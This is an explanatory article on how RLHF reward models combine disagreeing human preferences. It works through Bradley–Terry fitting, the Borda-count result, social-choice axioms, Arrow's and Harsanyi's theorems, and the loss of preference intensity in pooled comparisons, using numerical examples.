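# Combining diverse human preferences into one reward model: averages, worst-off groups and satisfaction quantiles

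## How a reward model learns from people who disagree

A large language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on human judgments, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. The language model then trains to produce responses that score highly.

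A single number can capture little of the disagreement between people who want different things. Some readers like long answers and others short ones, and some want a refusal where others want help. Social choice theory studies voting and other ways of turning many preferences into one decision, and researchers have recently applied it to reward models. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss functions of machine learning as implicit aggregation rules, which turn many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or score. On this view, a developer who trains a reward model has adopted such a rule, knowingly or not. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) goes further and treats alignment itself as partly a matter of finding fair principles for people's diverse values.

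### From comparisons to a policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is the usual example of how this training works in practice. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a plain text predictor, to imitate them. The contractors then served as raters, people whose judgments of model responses become training data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine responses, and the reward model learned from the pairwise comparisons within each ranking (nine responses yield 36). In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. The way the reward model had combined the raters' conflicting judgments therefore directly shaped the finished system, and nobody looked at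 the individual answers.

The fitting step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Fix a prompt, and write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two responses a and b. The chance that a rater prefers a is then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

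Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. For a single pair on its own, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds. If 60% of comparisons favor a, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A neural network fits many pairs at once, so each gap also depends on how raters judged similar responses. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

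What remains is to train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

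KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those that raters compared. The penalty also preserves some variety in the output. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, with π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β).

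A small β can turn a modest majority among the raters into near-certainty in the policy's output. Suppose the reference model produces only the two responses in the pair that split 60–40, each half the time. The best policy then gives response a 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy so that β × log(π(a)/π₀(a)) replaces the reward in the same Bradley–Terry loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that DPO still has the problem of combining different people's preferences, because it computes the score from the policy but doesn't determine whose preferences count.

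### Why raters disagree

Human raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from the same detailed instructions, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels behind two public datasets. Raters took opposite sides in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Both counts leave out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

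Some of this disagreement is random error. A rater may get tired, misread a line, or face two answers so similar that the choice is nearly arbitrary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method, reported significant disagreement even among labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, and that much of the training data consisted of pairs of similar outputs. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides an item's true label. Fixing mistakes or clarifying the instructions can usually remove this noise.

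Disagreement can also come from missing information. The whole of one HelpSteer2 prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response was a database's introduction to itself and its virtues, and the other was a command prompt awaiting input. Both are sensible readings, and the user could probably have settled the matter by saying which they wanted. In other cases, the reward model lacks information that the raters had. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) discusses a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Each rater knew which standard applied, but a single reward model trained on the combined data does not get that fact as an input, so the comparisons appear to contradict each other.

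Raters also disagree because they have different values, which here include tastes and interests as well as morals. A MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response rejects the idea and the other begins a list. More facts might change a few raters' minds, but not all of them. Differences in interests can be just as hard to resolve. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions and whose customers are mostly well off. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but for the minority who need it, that information may be the most useful part of the answer.

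A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would end the dispute. Repeated and more careful judgments reduce disagreement caused by random error. Giving people the missing fact resolves disagreement caused by a lack of information. Neither helps when people's values differ, so somebody has to decide.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some raters miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that individual preference, rather than rater error, explains most disagreement. That seems right, though reading a pair of responses shows what the dispute was about more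 reliably than whether the same rater would make the same choice the next day. The sorting also required judgment. When three of the researchers classified fresh examples separately, their agreement was 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why the fit treats every split as noise

The Bradley–Terry formula has one place for variation, the coin flip inside σ. It has no term for the person choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input hidden context, and they count all the cases above as instances of it, including random error. Their notation makes the loss of information easy to see. Let z stand for the hidden context, say the identity of the rater, and let u(a, z) be how good response a is in that context. In the training data, the share of comparisons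 that a wins against b is

p(a, b) = the average, over all z, of 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if the two are equal.

The fit depends on the hidden context z only through p(a, b), so it contains no information about why the comparisons came out as they did.

A 60–40 split in favor of a produces the same fitted reward gap, 0.41, in three situations that call for different policies. Everyone may slightly prefer a, with errors in judgment causing 40% of the choices to go to b. The best policy is then to give everyone a. Or everyone may agree that a suits beginners and b suits experts, but the prompt doesn't say which the user is, and 60% of raters pictured a beginner. In that case, the best policy is to ask the user. Or 60% of people may firmly want a and 40% firmly want b, in which case the policy has to deal with a conflict between two groups.

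When one person compares the same two responses many times, the share of wins gives some indication of how strongly they prefer one, because people waver more over close calls. But if many people each compare the responses once, the share may show only how many people prefer each one. The formula treats both shares the same way, so a large group with mild preferences can produce the same reward gap as a single person with strong ones.

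Developers often discard even more information before fitting begins by reducing several raters' labels to the majority's choice, so that a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote enter the data as the same record. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement. To see how reward models score the disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues restored them and trained several models. One was trained on the raters' combined scores to predict scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its average gap between the two responses was almost as large when raters strongly favored opposite responses (1.34 points) as when no rater opposed the majority's choice (1.57), and much larger than when most raters called the pair a tie (0.86). Bradley–Terry models behaved similarly, and training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not fix the problem.

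The standard method of pooling raters' answers is correct if the raters are all measuring one shared quantity with some error. More data then brings the estimate closer to the truth. Dai and Fleisig (2024) accept this in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. They divide the task into two problems: extending known preferences to responses nobody has rated, and deciding how to combine preferences that conflict. They found that RLHF research had focused almost exclusively on the first problem, which makes sense only if evaluators do not meaningfully disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that a single combined signal can also be useful when a system has to act, but they argue that a broadly acceptable response is no substitute for representing the range of what people prefer.

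### Terms for weighing and counting preferences

An ordinal preference only ranks responses. A cardinal preference also measures the distances between them, so one improvement can be called twice as large as another. Pairwise comparisons are ordinal. Some rating interfaces collect degrees of preference (Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley–Terry loss.

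Satisfaction, which economists call utility, measures how good a response is for one person on a numerical scale. Even if each person's scale is cardinal, their scores can't be compared directly, because one person's 8 may be a stricter scorer's 5. Any claim that one group loses more than another gains requires a common scale, and pairwise comparisons can't establish one without an extra assumption, however many are collected.

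In voting theory, an option's Borda count is the number of other options each voter ranks below it, added up over all voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. Another concept from voting theory is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Sometimes none exists, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

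A satisfaction quantile is the level of satisfaction at a chosen point in a population ranked from least to most satisfied. For example, the 10% quantile is the level that all but the least satisfied tenth reach or exceed.

Terms borrowed from elections need some care when applied to RLHF. As Dai and Fleisig point out, voters in a textbook election all rank the same short, fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, a rater sees only a few of the endless possible responses, few other raters see the same ones, and the reward model must also score text that nobody has compared.

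### Three groups and three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, x, y and z, and the population falls into three groups, with the same preferences within each group. The table gives each group's satisfaction with each response on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Share of people | Response x | Response y | Response z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 25% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
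| C | 15% | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are cardinal and comparable between groups, so a 4 is as good for a member of C as for a member of A. Real preference data contain no such scores. A developer would see only the choices, which would split 60–40 between x and y because group A prefers x and everyone else prefers y. This is the same split as before and, for this pair alone, the same gap of 0.41. Switching from x to y lowers the score by three points for each member of A, and raises it by four for each member of B and one for each member of C. No group considers z a great answer, but group C has nothing better.

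*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine it. Researchers have proposed several rules for combining feedback, and they do not all choose the same response from this table. The rules differ in how much weight they give each person's loss when no response suits everyone.

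## What pooling everyone's comparisons computes

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a short proof that a single Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. The proof's conditions are as important as its conclusion.

### The Borda theorem

Suppose that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, and that there is enough data for the recorded share of wins to equal the population's share p(a, b). Suppose also that the model can give each response any score at all. The loss is then the sum, over all pairs, of

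−p(a, c) log σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(c, a) log σ(r(c) − r(a)).

Raising r(a) slightly changes the term for the pair (a, c) at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), which is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences cancel out over all of a's opponents, so for every response a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every c other than a. The right-hand side is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters, or its Borda score for short. The fit reproduces each response's total exactly, though it may get the individual pairs wrong.

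The ranking follows from these totals. If r(a) is higher than r(b), the model predicts that a does better than b against every third response, and that a wins more than half of its comparisons with b. So a's predicted total is higher, and so is its Borda score. If r(a) and r(b) are equal, so are the totals. When a response wins all its comparisons, the best-fitting gap between its score and the others is infinite, so no minimum exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a unique solution, and the result still holds.

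In the example with groups A, B and C, suppose raters make no errors and compare all three pairs equally often. The table gives the share of comparisons each response wins.

| Response | Against x | Against y | Against z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| y | 0.40 | – | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| z | 0.40 | 0.15 | – | 0.55 |

Response y gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer x to y and 60% prefer x to z. With z's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 0.93 for x and 1.01 for y, so the model predicts that y beats x 52% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. It also overestimates how often x beats z (72% instead of 60%) and underestimates how often y beats z (73% instead of 85%), and these errors cancel out in each response's total. A policy trained at β = 0.1, from a reference model that produces all three responses equally often, would give y about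 twice as often as x, even though their scores differ by only 0.07.

The winner is y because its average place across everyone's rankings is higher than x's. Group A ranks y one place below x, group C ranks it one place above, and group B ranks it two places above because z lies between them. Weighted by group size, the net change from x to y is 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 − 0.60, or +0.05. This calculation leaves out how much satisfaction anyone gains or loses, and here y wins despite having lower average satisfaction (5.40, against 6.05 for x).

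*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simple example of this behavior, in which five people rank three colors. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, and the other two prefer red to green and green to blue. Red gets a Borda count of 7 and blue gets 6, even though a majority ranks blue first.

### Choosing the pairs

If raters compare only x and y, group B's second place disappears from the calculation and x wins with a gap of 0.41. Nobody's opinion has changed. The same thing happens by degrees when raters see some pairs more often than others. If n(a, c) is the number of times that raters compare a with c, the condition for the best fit becomes

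Σ n(a, c) × [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0,

so a pair that comes up more often has more influence on the scores. In the example, x and y tie when raters compare them 1.25 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Beyond that, x wins. Put differently, y wins if the x–y pair makes up a third of the data, and x wins if it makes up 40%. Whoever decides which pairs to collect is setting part of the voting rule, probably without thinking of it as a decision about whose preferences count.

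Duplicates have a similar effect. If we add a copy of x that raters can't tell apart from the original, each beats the other half the time. The Borda score of x rises to 1.70 and that of y to 1.65, so x now wins. Adding a copy of y instead also makes x win, by 1.80 to 1.75, while adding a copy of z extends y's lead. This matters in practice because the responses usually come from a language model, which may produce many versions of one answer and few of another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats robustness to near-duplicates as a basic requirement, meaning that a response and its near-copy should get nearly the same score and adding the copy should barely affect the other scores. The survey's remedy is to weight the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss, which requires deciding how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

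Keeping only the majority's label for each pair, which looks like routine data cleaning, also changes the rule. The same survey notes that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such labels ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes each response wins. In the example, x wins two, y wins one and z wins none, so x comes first, reversing the result obtained with everyone's labels.

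The pooled shares p(a, b) are enough to compute either rule, so a developer could in principle collect the data first and choose between them afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is essentially the only rule awarding points by ranking position that can be computed from pairwise shares. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, can't be computed from them. If one voter ranks b above a above c and another ranks c above a above b, every pair splits evenly, just as it does if the two voters' rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a. Yet a is nobody's first choice in the first case and one voter's first choice in the second.

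### Axioms for the fitted scores

Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should have whatever the voters think. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers a to b, then a gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can express it, then the fitted model must produce it.

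When the model can give each response any score, pooling satisfies Pareto optimality. Anyone who prefers a to b also prefers a to everything they rank below b, so if everyone prefers a to b, a has the higher Borda score. Pooling does not satisfy pairwise majority consistency. In the running example, the majorities give the order x, y, z, but the fit gives y, x, z.

Actual reward models have less freedom. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If the features are fixed, training chooses only the weights, so the score must be linear in the features. Ge and colleagues prove that under this restriction the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Their result covers a broad class of convex loss functions and holds even if every voter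 supplies a complete ranking and has preferences that are linear in the same features.

A fit can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with a single voter and a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose that responses have two features, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1), and that the voter's own weights are (0.5, 1). The voter's scores are then 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b. The squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1. Response a is far from the other two, and putting nearly all the weight on the first feature fits both of its comparisons well. Responses b and c are so close together that getting their order wrong adds little to the loss. The best weights are about (1.00, 0.06), which give c a score of −0.09 and place it below b.

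With several voters, disagreement has the same effect as the limit. Large score gaps on disputed pairs increase the loss, so the fitted weights stay small, and the pairs that differ most in their features largely determine the weights' direction. In the proof by Ge and colleagues, two groups disagree completely about three responses. The fit gives a slightly altered copy of one response a lower score than the original, though both groups prefer the copy.

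Fitting to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency in this setting. It doesn't restore Pareto optimality, and Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on the direction of each majority can. They propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights could place there and chooses the one with the most majority wins, never reversing a unanimous preference. Their work is theoretical, and they don't claim that the rule outperforms existing training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates both axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model and can handle incomplete preferences, but running it efficiently on large numbers of responses remains an open problem.

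Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the model larger does not guarantee Pareto optimality on every dataset if the model's size is fixed. Pareto optimality can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network of any fixed width with bounded weights. However, their counterexamples grow with the model. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses. On any particular dataset, a flexible enough model can give every response its own score, so the Borda theorem applies again and the scores follow unanimous preferences.

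Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is also rare in a large group of raters, so they treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A violation would then be more worrying, because a response would score higher than another despite being worse on every principle. They also show that the choice of pairs can prevent this, at least in an idealized setting. If the differences in features between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction, the linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

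### One label per pair

A 2025 result appears to conflict with these failures. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), Xiao and co-authors proved that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency when a single rater labels each pair. It then also satisfies Condorcet consistency, meaning that it ranks any Condorcet winner first.

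The Borda theorem suggests how both results can be true. With one label per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1. If one of m responses beats all the others in the data, its Borda score is m − 1 and no other response can score above m − 2, so it comes first. If all the labels fit a single ranking, the Borda scores are m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0, and the fit returns that ranking. But the "majority" on each pair is now the one person who labeled it, whereas in the running example and in the work of Ge and colleagues it is a majority of the whole population.

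The difference is large in practice. If we draw one rater at random for each of the three pairs in the example, x has a 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, chance of winning both its comparisons, y has a 34% chance and z has a 6% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the three responses tie. The fit is always faithful to the labels, but it ranks x, the population's Condorcet winner, alone in first place only 36% of the time.

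The favorable result probably does not describe ordinary practice, even though real datasets often have only one label per pair. A reward model learns from many thousands of prompts at once, and where it generalizes from one pair to similar pairs, it averages the labels of different raters. The more it generalizes, the closer its scores should come to those from pooled shares.

### Telling responses apart

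Dong and colleagues ask what happens as a reward model distinguishes more finely between responses. They write the score as g(φ(a)), where φ converts the response into features and g converts the features into a score, so two responses with identical features always get the same score. They then measure the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss that a predictor of the pairwise shares could achieve if it didn't have to use scores at all. The excess splits exactly into two parts:

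excess loss = average KL(p, p_φ) + average KL(p_φ, σ(r(a) − r(b))).

Here p_φ(a, b) is the average share over all pairs whose features match those of a and b. The first part, the embedding loss, measures the error from merging responses that raters can tell apart. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how badly the remaining shares fit any set of scores.

In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. The log-odds are log 2 for each pair, so they sum to 3 log 2 around the cycle. Differences between scores always sum to zero around a cycle, so no scores can fit all three pairs. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the cycle is hidden, but the model must then predict an even split for that pair, which actually splits two to one.

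An agreement cost can arise without a cycle in the majorities. In the running example, the log-odds are 0.41 for x over y, 1.73 for y over z and −0.41 for z over x, which add up to 1.73. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) separates matching the direction of every majority from matching its size. Scores can match every direction if the majorities contain no cycle, as in the running example. Matching every size under the Bradley–Terry formula is a stricter requirement, which the running example does not meet.

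As the features become finer, the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and three real datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench) and found that the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse.

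If finer features keep all the information in the coarser ones, however, and g can be any function, the model can ignore the extra detail and reproduce its earlier scores, so the lowest achievable total error can't increase. In the three-response circle, the total is the same with or without the merger, and only the division between the two parts changes. An optimum at an intermediate level of detail must come from something else, such as limits on g, imperfect training or too little data. In general, better features can remove the first kind of error, but no features will make incompatible shares fit a single set of scores.

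### Arrow's theorem and reward models

Arguments about the limits of RLHF often cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that combine individual voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, whatever rankings the voters hold. No such rule can meet three conditions at once: it ranks a above b whenever every voter does, its ordering of a and b depends only on how each voter orders those two options (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and no single voter dictates the result.

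The theorem applies directly to a reward model when the list of responses is fixed and voters rank all of them, because scores always produce a ranking. Pooling with unrestricted scores respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. Suppose that members of group B raise their rating of z from 4 to 7. They now prefer z to y, which lowers y's Borda score to 1.00, while x stays at 1.20 and wins. Although nobody has changed their mind about how x compares with y, the pooled order of the two has reversed.

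The theorem guarantees only that some set of rankings will cause trouble for any rule, not that pooling will go wrong on a particular dataset. An and Du note that classical guarantees of this kind typically ignore how real preferences are distributed. The theorem's assumptions also fit linear reward models poorly, since voters whose preferences are linear in a few features can't hold every possible ranking. That restriction might have avoided the problem, but Ge and colleagues show that the standard fit can violate even unanimous preferences.

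Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input can't work. They argue that which axioms are worth having depends on the decision. Independence may be worth giving up if the alternatives carry useful information about how much people care.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules whose inputs are rankings. A rule that averaged satisfaction scores comparable between people would order x and y using only the scores for x and y, respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator. However, pairwise comparisons alone don't give a developer such scores.

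## Maximizing average satisfaction

The average rule chooses the response with the highest mean satisfaction across the population. If w(g) is group g's share of people and u(a, g) is how satisfied its members are with response a, the rule maximizes

ū(a) = Σ w(g) × u(a, g), summed over the groups.

In the example with groups A, B and C, response x has an average satisfaction of 0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 1, or 6.05. Response y averages 5.40 and z averages 4.00, so x wins. A majority also prefers x, but the average rule chooses it because group A's gain outweighs the other groups' loss. If group A rated y at 7.5 instead of 6, y's average would rise to 6.30 and y would win, even though every group would still rank the three responses in the same order.

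A developer would train a policy this way by replacing the reward in the standard objective with ū. With β = 1 and a reference model that produces the three responses equally often, the best policy gives x 61% of the time, y 32% and z 8%.

Maximizing the average sets no minimum for anyone's satisfaction, so x wins even though it leaves group C at 1 out of 10. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* how to maximize the average while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the example, requiring every group's satisfaction to be at least 2 would rule out x, and y would win.

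### Harsanyi's argument

The best-known argument for adding up satisfaction comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who derived the rule in 1955 from premises about choosing between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites his theorem as the justification for training on average utility.

Harsanyi assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes, but real people often don't. In a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people value certainty in a way that no set of utilities can explain. Defenders of the premise reply that it describes how people would choose after careful thought, but then the utilities are harder to measure from people's actual choices.

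Harsanyi assumes that society's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility too. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this ignores whether people get a fair chance. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and it would be equally good for either to get it. Many people think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving the kidney to the first patient. On Harsanyi's premise, the toss is no better, because both of its results are equally good.

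The next premise, Pareto indifference, is that society is indifferent between two lotteries if every person is. For example, one coin toss might give two people 10 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while another gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other, with the coin deciding who gets the 10. Each person expects 5 either way, so society must be indifferent, even though the second lottery always ends in inequality and the first never does. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to reject the premise.

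These assumptions already imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Because of Pareto indifference, society's utility depends only on the individual utilities. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each person's utility is midway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is society's. The same is true for other proportions, and a function that behaves this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, the weights are positive.

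Harsanyi gets from a weighted sum to an unweighted one by adding the assumption that society treats people symmetrically. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that expected-utility theory doesn't provide the units this requires. Doubling all of one person's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody decides what counts as one unit for each person.

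Harsanyi's theorem also may not carry over to reward models, because they measure utility differently. On Harsanyi's scale, an outcome has a utility of 5 if the person is indifferent between getting it for sure and a coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 0 and 10. Reward models get their scale from how consistently people choose between two definite responses, and the two scales may not match. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities are for definite outcomes, while the theorem is about lotteries.

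### Choosing the units

Suppose we multiply group C's scores by ten, so that x, y and z are worth 10, 20 and 40 to its members. The averages become 7.4 for x, 8.1 for y and 9.4 for z, so z wins, although nobody's ranking of the responses has changed. Response x wins with any multiplier below 5.33, y wins between 5.33 and 5.67, and z wins above that, so any of the three can come first depending on the unit used for 15% of the population. Changing the zero point doesn't affect the result, since adding 10 to all of group C's scores raises every average by 1.5.

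An obvious remedy is to put everyone's satisfaction on the same scale before averaging. Several methods do this, and they give different results for the example.

| Scaling | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6.05 | 5.40 | 4.00 | x |
| Group C multiplied by ten | 7.40 | 8.10 | 9.40 | z |
| Each group's scores stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.28 | x |
| Each group's scores divided so that they sum to 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 | y |

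Stretching the scores treats everyone's best and worst responses as equally far apart in satisfaction. A person who finds all three responses almost equally good then counts as much as someone who finds one of them terrible.

Most research on averaging rewards instead bases the unit of satisfaction on the noise in people's choices, assuming that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. This unit is the same for everyone only if equal differences in satisfaction make everyone's choices equally consistent. A careful reader with a mild preference may choose as consistently as a careless reader with a strong one, and this method would treat their preferences as equally strong.

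### How pooled comparisons hide intensity

Even with a common unit, pooled comparisons can point the wrong way. Suppose a developer is considering a change to a response, and that 80% of people value the change at +1 and 20% at −10. The mean is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, so the average rule rejects it. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of comparisons that favor the change is

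0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−10) = 0.585.

The pooled labels favor the change by 58.5% to 41.5%, and a reward model fitted to them gives it a positive score of 0.34.

The logistic curve flattens out at both ends. Someone who loses 5 already votes against the change more than 99% of the time, so larger losses can barely affect the count. If the minority's loss grows from 5 to 100, the mean falls from −0.2 to −19.2, but the share in favor only falls from 58.6% to 58.5%. Aouad and colleagues show that, in this kind of example, the pooled labels favor the change once a little over 68% of people value it at +1, however much everyone else loses.

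They also describe the bias as a set of weights. If the score is linear in the features, and the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. For a gap of t, the variance is σ(t) × (1 − σ(t)), which is 0.25 for a coin flip (t = 0), 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. People who are nearly certain of their choices therefore get almost no weight.

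In general, no method of fitting anonymous labels can fix this. If everyone valued the change at +0.34, the labels would also split 58.5 to 41.5, but the mean would be positive. With one label per person, the two populations produce the same data even though they require opposite decisions.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove this impossibility for any continuous model of how satisfaction affects choices. One of their proofs takes any population, makes everyone's preferences, say, a thousand times stronger, and adds indifferent people until the original people are a thousandth of the total. The mean rewards stay the same, but almost all the labels are now coin flips. The multiplier can be as large as we like, so an algorithm that could always recover the ranking by mean reward, from an amount of data that depended only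 on those means, would have to recover it from pure noise.

### Which combinations choice data can support

Shirali and colleagues also ask which ways of combining people's rewards are well defined when the rewards are inferred from choices. They sort raters into types, each with its own reward function. Choices reveal only the differences between a type's rewards, so adding a constant to any type's rewards should not change how the combination ranks responses. They conclude that the combination must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant (an affine function). If the weights are the types' shares of the population, the weighted sum is the average reward.

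To protect the least satisfied group, we can pick the option whose lowest score from any group is highest. But adding a constant to one group's scores can change which option wins. In the running example, the lowest score that any group gives is 1 for x, 2 for y and 4 for z, so z wins. If we add 10 to all of group C's scores, the lowest scores become 2, 6 and 4, and y wins. Group C would make the same choices either way, so we can't use comparisons to determine which set of scores is right.

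An increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its cube, ranks responses the same way as the sum, so the condition on rankings determines the order of responses but not the exact formula. More importantly, the argument assumes that each type's zero point is unknown but its unit is known. If group C's choices were ten times noisier than the model assumes for the same stakes, its true scores would be ten times larger than the fitted ones, and the average would also pick the wrong response. The result also concerns only what can be learned from choices, so it is no reason to prefer averages when satisfaction levels are known from another source. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and say that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

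Standard training doesn't maximize average satisfaction, even where that average is well defined. DPO, like a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons, ranks responses by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with summaries of three lengths and three equally large types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so DPO prefers it.

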